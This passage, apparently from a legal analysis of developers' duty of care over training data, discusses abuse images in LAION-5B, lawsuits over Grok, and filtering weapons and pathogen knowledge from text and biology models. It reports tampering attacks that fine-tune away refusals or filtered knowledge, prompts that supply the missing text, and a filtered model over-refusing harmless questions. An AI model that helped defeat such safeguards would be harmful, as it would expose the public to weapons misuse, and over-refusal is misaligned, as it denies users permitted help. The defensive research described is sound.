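Between February and April 2024, LAION obtained about 14 million hashes from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and 3,114 from Thiel. It could compare these with its own hashes without anyone opening a link, because it had hashed the pictures in its dataset in early 2023 so that users could tell whether somebody had swapped the picture behind a link. LAION found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated, and released Re-LAION-5B without them on 30 August 2024. It also removed about 65 million other entries that had high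 "unsafe" scores and suspicious keywords, which hides the matched links among many others. In total, LAION removed 1.1 per cent of the dataset. A stricter version, without most of the pornography, left out 3 per cent.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, and says this refutes estimates of many thousands. The first claim is roughly right, but the second goes too far, because LAION matched exact hashes. It would have missed resized copies of listed pictures and any picture that neither partner had listed by July 2024. LAION adds that many of the links were probably dead. That would limit what a person could download in 2024, but a model trained before the links died had already learned from the pictures.

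LAION could not recall the models either. Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and in his study he urged websites to stop distributing those without safety measures. Stability AI told 404 Media that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, and that Stability AI's own models used a filtered subset of LAION-5B.

### Amazon's scans

Amazon scanned the material it had collected for its AI models and removed suspect items before training. A Bloomberg investigation revealed this on 29 January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) summarises the findings. Amazon submitted 380,000 of the about 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated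 images, although the press had taken the NCMEC total as evidence of a surge in such abuse images.

Nobody outside Amazon knows how many of the 380,000 reports concerned real abuse images. The company said it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Such a threshold is sensible for removing images, because a corpus of billions of pictures loses nothing important if a few hundred thousand harmless ones are deleted. A false report does more harm, because it takes up the time of people who are trying to find abused children. A careful developer could therefore use a loose threshold to decide what to delete, and a stricter one, or a human reviewer with legal permission, to decide what to report.

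NCMEC also complained that Amazon's reports left out the file, its hash and where Amazon had found the picture, so investigators could do nothing with them. "They choose not to give detail," the centre told Pfefferkorn. A provenance record with the address and date of each download would have supplied much of the missing information, if Amazon had passed it on. But a negligence suit over an uninformative report would probably fail, because Amazon had no special relationship with the abusers or their victims, and the federal reporting statute doesn't specify what a report must contain.

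A plaintiff suing another developer could still use the scans as evidence that a large company can check a commercial corpus in advance. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the one tug line that supplied radios was similar evidence of what tug owners could do.

### Known hazard, cheap test, grave harm

Of all the dangers in training data, child abuse images probably make the easiest case for a duty of care. Anybody who copies billions of pictures from the open web can expect some of them to show abuse. Facebook alone made more than 21 million reports of such material in 2022. According to 404 Media, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the organisation had tried to remove illegal pictures but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 a user flagged a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, a site that hosted the dataset. Seven months later, one of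 the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and they had removed it anyway.

Checking for known abuse images takes much less work while a developer is building a dataset than afterwards. LAION had to download each picture anyway, to test whether its caption fitted, and could have computed a hash at the same time with very little extra work. Scanning all of LAION-5B later through PhotoDNA, at the service's default rate of five queries a second, would take about 37 years. Thiel thinks that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation, it could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset. Instead, it relied on a classifier and its own keywords, including "underaged", a word that people who post such pictures tend to avoid. Hash lists had existed for years, and once LAION, a non-profit with limited resources, asked for them, it finished checking the dataset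 in a few months.

The harm is grave, and part of it occurs regardless of what the model later does. Each developer who downloads the dataset makes a new copy of a picture that its subject has spent years trying to suppress. A plaintiff who sues over the copying does not have to prove that cleaner training data would have changed the model's output, which is the hardest step in a case like Garcia's.

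Yet ordinary negligence law might still leave that plaintiff without compensation, because the injury may be purely emotional. Congress has partly filled this gap with Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography offences claim at least $150,000 per violation. But those offences generally require the defendant to have acted knowingly, so the statute does not obviously reach a developer who never checked its training data. A careless developer may therefore not be liable under either negligence law or the statute.

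Criminal law also discourages checking. An American online service must report apparent abuse images once it becomes aware of them, but it has no duty to search. A developer that never scans its corpus therefore has nothing to report. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University told 404 Media that "companies just don't want to know". A duty of care would weaken the incentive not to look, because a court would ask what a prudent developer would have discovered.

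Such a duty could not require the developer to look at the pictures. In the United States, a researcher who deliberately searches for abuse images and opens them risks prosecution. Canadian law has an exception for research, and in Britain an agreement with prosecutors lets the Internet Watch Foundation view and keep such images. Rogers and a colleague at Purdue have police status and work in a secure room inside a law enforcement building, which few AI companies could arrange. But Thiel and LAION did their matching without viewing any images, so the legal limits on viewing don't excuse a developer for failing to check. A prudent developer would run the hashes, exclude any matches, and leave any viewing to an organisation with permission.

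### What a hash list cannot find

Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already reported, so it misses new photographs and newly generated images. Exact matching also misses altered copies. Classifiers such as Thorn's can look for unknown images but make more errors. Neither method can establish the age of a young adult in an anonymous nude photograph, or whether she agreed to its publication. Thiel found many intimate images in LAION-5B that their subjects probably never wanted online.

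Even after a scan removes every listed abuse image, a generator can still make new ones if its training data contains both pornography and ordinary pictures of children. To prevent that, the developer would have to leave out one or the other. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the abuse images he found had an "unsafe" score above 90 per cent. LAION had already published these scores, so a filter based on them would have removed most of the abuse images and much of the pornography. The developers of the early Stable Diffusion models trained on this material anyway.

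Leaving out pornography has greater drawbacks than a hash scan, because some adults want to generate it and may lawfully do so. A court would have to weigh their interest, and any general loss of quality in how the model draws human bodies, against the risk to children. The result is less certain than with the hash scan, although the scores made the filtering itself easy.

### Whether dataset publishers owe a duty

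In *Garcia* the judge considered whether Google was liable as the supplier of a component. LAION raises a similar question about the supplier of a dataset. Soh (2023) argues in *Duties for datasets* that imposing duties only on the providers of finished AI systems gives too little protection, because a system's behaviour depends largely on its training data. Using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the GPT language models as case studies, Soh considers how existing tort law could impose duties on dataset providers too. Soh thinks a duty is more appropriate where the provider intends the dataset for a risky use, actively influences the outputs of the resulting systems, and publishes the data without safety restrictions or warnings.

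LAION fits these conditions poorly. It described the dataset as a research tool, although Stability AI's funding strongly suggested that commercial image generators would follow. It influenced the outputs by deciding which pairs of pictures and captions to keep, but the developers chose which parts of the dataset to use and how to train on them. LAION also published warnings, telling users that the dataset was uncurated, recommending it for research only, and attaching the "unsafe" scores.

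The third condition works best when the people who read the warning can protect those at risk. If a publisher says that its medical images come from a single hospital, a developer can test the system on other patients. A general warning doesn't protect the child in a photograph this way, because each developer who reads it and still downloads everything makes another copy. For listed abuse images, the ordinary duty to avoid creating foreseeable risks therefore seems a better basis than Soh's conditions, and a warning should not discharge that duty.

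LAION told 404 Media that its datasets offer only links, not images. That may not help even under criminal law, where the status of such links is unclear. Vencu himself guessed in 2021 that distributing a link to an abuse image "can be deemed illegal". The argument is weak in negligence, because people must download the images to train on LAION-5B, so LAION could foresee the copying as easily as if it had posted the files itself.

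The publisher can check with the least effort, since one scan protects everyone who later downloads the dataset. But the developer also has a duty to check, because the picture behind a link can change after the publisher's scan, hash lists grow, and the developer ends up with the files. Google's researchers audited LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset, after using it to train their Imagen model but before releasing anything. They found pornography and racist slurs, and judged it unfit for public use. Google told 404 Media that it never released that model. If a court had been asked to divide the blame for LAION-5B, it could have assigned some to the publisher and some to the developers, as Hand did with the barge and the tug.

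### The class action over Grok

A lawsuit filed in federal court in San Jose on 26 August 2026 may test some of this. The plaintiff, Jane Doe 1, accuses xAI of training its Grok model on pictures of her abuse and of using Grok to generate new ones. Her abuser began making pictures when she was pre-school age, and they have circulated for about 20 years. She wants to represent a class of thousands of people. According to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026), she seeks damages under Masha's Law and an order that xAI destroy any illegal material it holds.

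Her lawyers claim that xAI's dataset included her original pictures, whose hashes child protection organisations have listed for years. They also claim that xAI reuses Grok's own abusive images as training data, which Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) says could create a cycle. The complaint gives little detail to support either claim. Grok's terms of service treat anything posted on X, the same company's social network, as training material. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* reports the inference that the model was therefore probably trained on abuse images posted there. The terms make it possible that her pictures were used in this way, but they don't show that they were.

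Her evidence about Grok's output is better. Her lawyers told the Guardian that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used the fingerprints of the original series to identify AI-generated images of her on X (the report appears in the Irish Examiner as *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). But Grok can also edit pictures that users upload. If a new image is close enough to an old one for their fingerprints to match, a likely explanation is that somebody gave Grok the old one to alter. The model could also have memorised a picture that appeared many times in its training data, and only xAI's records are likely to show which happened.

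Those records could settle the question faster than in *Garcia*. If xAI has kept its training data, an expert could compare it with the hashes of her pictures without looking at any of them. A match would not prove that xAI had trained on the pictures if the company removed them before training, as Amazon did. If xAI scanned its data before training and kept the results, it has a strong defence.

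xAI and its parent, SpaceX, did not answer the Guardian's request for comment. In January Elon Musk had said that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. When Oregon and Virginia brought separate suits over Grok's images in November, the company said that users had deliberately evaded its safeguards and that its classifiers check every prompt and every output, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. That statement does not address the training data.

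Press reports describe no ruling on Doe's claims. In September, a federal judge in California refused to pause a different class action over Grok's sexual images of women or move it to Texas, but that decision concerned procedure (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

Another group of plaintiffs has better evidence about the training data but will find causation harder to prove. In July 2026 their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser added Stability AI to an existing suit against xAI. They allege that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain abuse images and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies built "nudify" apps on them. They can cite Stanford's study of LAION-5B, but Stanford published it after the early models came out, so they will need other evidence of what Stability AI knew at the time. The class consists of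 people whose photographs as minors were turned into sexual images, whether or not the dataset includes images of them. If a model can make such images because it learned from adult pornography, a hash scan of the dataset for known abuse images would not have prevented their injuries. Their stronger argument about training data would then be that Stability AI should have left out the pornography.

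## Filtering weapons knowledge out of text models

A developer loses nothing by deleting abuse images, but a paper on how a virus enters human cells may help a vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist. A plaintiff who says a developer should have removed such papers therefore needs evidence that a model trained without them would have been safer and still useful. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have produced such evidence by training two language models from scratch, identical except that one learns from a filtered corpus, and comparing them. These experiments already exist for weapons knowledge, whereas Garcia's expert would have had to commission one.

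### The Deep Ignorance models

In the most thorough of these experiments, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build an open-weight model that would still lack knowledge of biological weapons after someone tampered with it. EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open-weight models, ran the experiment with partners at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

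Publishing research on real weapons instructions would be dangerous, so the study used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test, written by experts, on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need. One question is about which viruses can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The test comes with a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

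The filter's first stage was a simple text search of more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms, which a language model had extracted from those papers. About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking and passed at once. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples estimated the probability that each remaining document was dangerous. A leaflet telling people to cover their coughs might contain suspicious words, but the classifier would let it through. Because the classifier processed so few documents, it used about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

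The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the last 50 billion from higher-quality sources. For the "strong filter" model, they deleted every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 per cent of the main corpus and 9.36 per cent of the final portion. For the "weak filter" model, they filtered the main corpus the same way but used the classifier on the final portion, removing 4.96 per cent of it. Both filters therefore removed many harmless documents.

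Measuring what the models knew was hard, because a test-taker can score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version of the test, in which the model rated each answer separately and so could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but above a model treated with circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal signals when a forbidden topic comes up.

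The researchers saw no clear loss outside biology on four tests of general knowledge and common sense. In a blog post about the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, they add that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They were surprised that deleting so much text did so little damage, and concluded that filtering too little is probably a more common mistake than filtering too much.

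That conclusion is slightly too favorable to the filter. The team left virology and medical genetics out of its tests on harmless biology because these fields overlap with the material it had removed. Virologists are the users most likely to need that material, so the experiment provides little evidence about the largest part of what users lose to the filter.

Even so, the filtered models give a plaintiff a reasonable alternative design, which Garcia never had, and anybody can download one and compare it with its unfiltered twin. A commercial developer would reply that the twin is not its product. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, and they did not try to match the best models of its size. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's model scored 85.2 per cent on the same test with its safeguards removed.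 A model with so much more knowledge might work out a missing fact from related ones, and testing a smaller model cannot rule that out.

### Tampering, and information in the prompt

To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned their models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a business could disable it by accident while adapting a model to its own documents. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same text had no such effect, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

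In the 2026 conference version of the study, O'Brien and colleagues still say that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably do it for several thousand. The researchers think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, since WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their papers and questions, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. EleutherAI therefore claims only that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, and hopes this is enough against attackers who are short of data.

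The filter offers almost no protection when the dangerous information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore find what its developer left out of the corpus. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

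Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack, and when O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models, they found no consistent benefit from the filtering. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a few documents, whereas a model can be abusive or comply with a criminal's request without precise knowledge. If they are right, it will be harder to blame a corpus for a chatbot's manner, as Garcia did, than for the facts the chatbot provides.

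### Three other experiments

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering cut a model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a reduction of one third, because guessing alone would earn 25 per cent:

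(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 1/3

The calculation is fair, but the model had little dangerous knowledge to lose. Anthropic describes the model's size only as "medium". Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

The researchers' comparison of filters is at least as useful to a court as their main result. They tried six ways of recognising dangerous documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their test documents, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. They used a much smaller classifier instead, and in one trial added the larger model as a second check. A model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think the cause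 may be that they had tested the classifiers on documents written by AI, which differ from real web pages. A developer who chose a filter for its test accuracy, and never trained a model to check the effect, could easily end up with a filter that fails in the same way.

Document filters also discard useful text, because a long article about farming may contain only one sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real weapons capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly a 30th of the computation. After token filtering, it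 predicted medical text about as well as one trained with a 7,000th of the computation, and it also lost a little knowledge of biology.

Token filtering and document filtering both worked better as the models grew, which matters because commercial models are far larger than the ones tested. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a great deal from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses. They could teach the token-filtered model to decline medical questions and still answer others, but the document-filtered model began refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

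In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, went beyond filtering in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting medical text. Their models had between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the largest one up to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 20 novels, and the attacker eventually overcame every method the researchers tried.

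The figure of 0.10 million tokens for filtering alone is hard to reconcile with the Deep Ignorance result, in which 300 million tokens were not enough. Much of this 3,000-fold gap probably comes from the different tests used. O'Brien and colleagues set exam questions, which require particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which can improve quickly as the model picks up vocabulary and style. The two teams also used different subjects, filters and model sizes. In court, each side could cite the number it preferred, and an expert would have to run both tests on one model to settle the matter.

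### A worked example

The Hand formula asks whether these benefits justify the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter would cost a developer $1 million in computing and $4 million in lost usefulness, and that it might prevent a biological attack causing $10 billion of harm. The filter does not change how bad an attack would be, only how likely it is, so it pays if it lowers the probability by more than

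$5 million / $10 billion = 1/2,000

The computing cost is the easiest of these inputs to check. The Deep Ignorance filtering run used 2,880 chip-hours on a corpus of roughly 550 billion tokens. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Filtering that many tokens at the same rate would take about 125,000 chip-hours and cost about $370,000 at the assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, so $1 million is a generous estimate.

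Lost usefulness is harder to measure, but a developer can give biologists the filtered and unfiltered models and see how much less useful the filtered one is to them. Some of the loss is not commercial. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filters can remove a historical event or a political viewpoint, and that other developers' models will have the same gap if they are trained on filtered public datasets. Hand was willing to count a bargee's liberty as part of the burden, so a court could count this loss too, though it is a stronger objection to broad filters than to one aimed at weapons.

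A developer can also reduce the usefulness lost to filtering. A two-stage filter keeps harmless documents that a word list would delete. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model on the removed material. If such measures cut the loss from $4 million to $1 million, the filter would be worth its cost even if it reduced the risk by only 1 in 5,000.

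Developers could also keep the knowledge in the model and control access to it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training a model to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker, which the provider's servers can insert but users cannot. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, this might be a better design than filtering. It is a poor alternative for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can insert the marker.

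Nobody can measure the change in probability well, because attacks of this kind are too rare to calculate a frequency from. Whether the filter is worth its cost also depends heavily on the chance of an attack without it. If the chance of an attack through this model is 1 in 100, the filter needs to remove only a twentieth of that risk to be worth its cost. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the filter has to remove half. At 1 in 10,000, even a perfect filter would cost more than it saves.

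The experiments measure test scores, so they don't show how much filtering reduces the chance of an attack. Anthropic's filter cut a model's margin over guessing on a multiple-choice test by a third. If an expert treated this as a one-third reduction in the chance of an attack, the filter would be worth its cost as long as the original chance was above about 1 in 670. But the chance of an attack need not fall by the same proportion. A weapon requires many steps, and one missing fact might stop an attacker completely, or the attacker might find it in a minute with a web search. A plaintiff would do better to rely on the filter's low cost and the size of the harm, and to show that other developers thought the precaution worth taking.

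### Misuse by a third party

Even if leaving out the filter was careless, the plaintiff must show that this choice caused the injury. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes away its refusals, and uses its advice to make a pathogen that kills several people. The developer will say that a criminal caused the deaths.

That defence usually fails if the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that it was, and developers' own documents support them. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training who want such weapons. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI went further and fine-tuned gpt-oss, an open-weight model, to see how much harm an adversary could do with it.

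But the attacker has also retrained the model, which Choi thinks strengthens the developer's defence. The filtering experiments suggest dividing such cases by where the dangerous knowledge came from. If the attacker only removed the model's refusals, the knowledge came from the developer's corpus, where the developer chose to leave it. If the developer had filtered the corpus and the attacker had to collect thousands of papers and train the model on them, the knowledge came from the attacker. A filter can therefore help a developer in court even when it fails to prevent the attack.

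### Information available elsewhere

The developer's better argument is that the attacker would have succeeded anyway. The papers behind WMDP are published science. O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably adds little.

That argument is strongest for isolated facts, but a model can also explain a paper to somebody who could not have understood it alone, or work out why an experiment failed. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with the model, if investigators recover them. An expert could ask a filtered version the same questions and see which answers get worse. The claim fails if the useful advice was general laboratory technique, which no sensible filter would remove.

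If a filter would have stopped only a third of such attacks, a victim cannot prove to the civil standard that its absence caused the harm, as with the harmful replies in *Garcia*, unless something distinguishes this attacker from the rest. The attacker's skill may do so. A trained virologist has the best chance of making a weapon, but is also the most able to find the papers the filter would have removed. An amateur depends more on the model, so an amateur's victim has a stronger case, although amateurs are less likely to succeed.

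Developers make a similar argument about other models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* examines whether releasing the model would significantly advance the frontier of biological capability. Reflection judges Beam by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what is already available, and rates its effect on biological weapons as "Limited". Beam scored 52 per cent on the text-only questions of a virology test, against 21.1 per cent for human experts. But GLM-5.2, another open-weight model that an attacker could have used instead, scored 56.4 per cent.

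If courts accepted this argument without limit, no developer would be liable once two comparable models were available, since each could point to the other's model. Courts already relax the ordinary test of causation when two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house. It is doubtful that they would do the same for a model that the attacker could have used but didn't. They might more readily treat the availability of other models as a reason the filter had little value. The developer would then at least have to show that the other models were equally helpful when it made its decision, and the developer of the first such model could still be liable.

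### Other safeguards on closed models

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has other ways to stop an attacker. xAI's card for Grok 4 Fast describes filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, in addition to the refusals trained into the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar arrangement against cyberattacks, combining refusals, classifiers that monitor use, and later investigation of suspicious accounts.

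These measures reduce what a data filter can add. Suppose that in the worked example they stop nine out of ten attacks. The filter then affects only the one in ten that get through, so to be worth $5 million it must lower the underlying chance of an attack by 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 2,000. A closed developer could reasonably spend the money on better monitoring instead.

However, the absence of a data filter matters more once an attacker has evaded the refusals and monitoring, because only missing knowledge could then have kept the model from answering. A plaintiff may therefore find it easier to prove that filtering would have helped in that case, although it may be harder to prove that a closed developer should have filtered.

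An open-weight developer cannot monitor people who run the model privately. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests. That helps with ordinary users but gives little assurance about someone who retrains the model. Filtering is one of the few precautions that still have some effect after the developer releases the weights, so the case for a duty to filter is strongest for open-weight models.

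The developer can also test what dangerous capability remains after filtering. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, and the company's safety advisers concluded that it still did not reach the "High" level of biological and chemical capability that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. This is good evidence of care, but it does not show how much the data filter contributed, because the model might have stayed below the threshold without one.

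### What other developers do

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court may hold that the developers who filter are right to do so, even if others do not. But it is hard to find out who filters. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers say they filter, but that none explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked.

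OpenAI has been comparatively specific about its open-weight model. *gpt-oss*, an online version of the model's card, says that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using CBRN filters it had already built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* adds that the company cut the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half. The corpus contained trillions of tokens, so the filter had moved from research into commercial use by August 2025, much as the better-equipped tugs already carried radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

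Other descriptions are too vague to show whether the company removed any documents about weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the card for a closed model, says that the company filters rigorously to "mitigate potential risks", and gives personal information and sexual material involving minors as examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* says that the text was "curated and filtered for quality and safety". xAI's card for Grok 4 Fast mentions removing duplicates and classifying data "to ensure data quality and safety".

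Reflection's report on Beam, published in November 2026, is more informative because it discloses a gap in the company's filtering. Reflection removed duplicates, sensitive personal data and sexually explicit material, and says that future filtering will include detection "for individual harms". The company evidently had not yet built a filter for weapons knowledge, more than a year after OpenAI had used one on an open-weight model and EleutherAI had published its method. Reflection could point to its assessment of marginal risk and its extensive safety training. A plaintiff would answer that the method was public, cheap and suited to a model that anybody can alter.

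It would be much harder to fault a developer for not using token-level filtering or the method in *DETER*. Published tests of both have used medicine in place of weapons, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters for token-level filtering and 1.03 billion for *DETER*, while Beam has 501 billion. Choi's reasonable modeller does not have to adopt research at that stage. Developers in a neighbouring field have gone further with the basic method. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the "safeguard of choice" for models trained on biological sequences.

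Secrecy makes it hard to prove whether filtering out weapons knowledge is industry custom. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter this way, "and who knows if they do it" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). She thinks they hide the details partly to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. A developer that wants to rely on custom would have to disclose its own filter's settings and error rates, and find a competitor or expert willing to describe what others do. A plaintiff could demand the same records in discovery and learn whether "filtered for safety" meant that the developer used a weapons classifier or just blocked a list of pornographic websites.

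## Leaving dangerous pathogens out of biology models

Developers of biology models have been more open than most chatbot companies about what they leave out of their training data. A biological foundation model learns from DNA or protein sequences, and scientists then adapt it to many tasks. DNA is a string of four chemical letters and a protein is a string of 20 kinds of amino acid, so a developer can train a model on them in much the same way as on English text. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes Evo 2, one of the largest such models, which the non-profit Arc Institute built with Nvidia and several universities. Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter of a genome. The larger of its two versions has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters.

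After training, the model can estimate how probable any sequence is. Natural selection removes many harmful mutations, so sequences that don't work are rare in the training data. Biologists can therefore use the model to score a mutation it has never met:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation does damage. A doctor might use such scores to judge a mutation in a breast cancer gene, but someone could also use them to find which changes a virus can tolerate. These models can also write new sequences. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that 16 of 285 AI-designed bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, worked in the laboratory. Such phages may one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. A model that could design human viruses equally well would be dangerous.

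### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. EvolutionaryScale removed virus data from the training data for ESM3-open, the open-weight version of its protein model ESM3. It also removed some proteins found in organisms on an official American list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

The usual safeguards for chatbots don't suit these models. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that a model of DNA or proteins cannot detect what its user intends, so a developer cannot train it to refuse a request. Both developers also released their models' weights, so they could not monitor users. This left data exclusion as their main safeguard.

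Brixi and colleagues checked that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly, and its mutation scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of proteins from human viruses. When the researchers prompted it to complete such proteins, its outputs were essentially random. They ran these tests on the model as released, but they warn that "task-specific post-training may circumvent this risk mitigation measure". In a lawsuit, that sentence would be good evidence that the developers foresaw the problem.

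### BioRiskEval

Eight months later, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily fine-tuning could undo the exclusion. It used the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and a new set of tests, BioRiskEval. The tests measure how well a model predicts 10.2 million viral sequences collected from humans, how well its scores match measurements of 156,178 mutations, and how much its internal signals reveal about the lethality of influenza strains in mice.

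After brief fine-tuning on related viruses, Evo 2 could predict genetic sequences from a species that the researchers had held back about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. The fine-tuning took less than an hour on one H100 chip. When they held back a whole genus, a larger group of related species, fine-tuning helped much less. Predictions improved by about 20 per cent in one experiment and not significantly in the other.

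Fine-tuning for 29 chip-hours raised the average correlation between Evo 2's mutation scores and laboratory results from 0.03 to 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. That is close to the result for ESM-2, an older protein model whose training data included viruses. The researchers also reached about 0.16 without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple statistical formula to Evo 2's internal signals. The model had evidently learned something relevant to human viruses from other organisms, which the developers' tests of its output had not detected.

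But a correlation of 0.16 is poor. In their blog post *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call the model's abilities too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised today. The influenza result looks stronger, with a correlation of 0.46. Yet the same method reached about 0.26 with Llama, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, so some of the signal probably has little to do with biological knowledge. There is also no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is hard to say how much ability the exclusion removed.

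### Protein models with and without viruses

In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compared protein models trained on a full public database with models trained on filtered versions of it. The team, which included several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, made the comparison at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model from scratch using the design of ESM-2. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms.

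Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On mutations in other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both, so filtering selectively reduced the gains on viral proteins.

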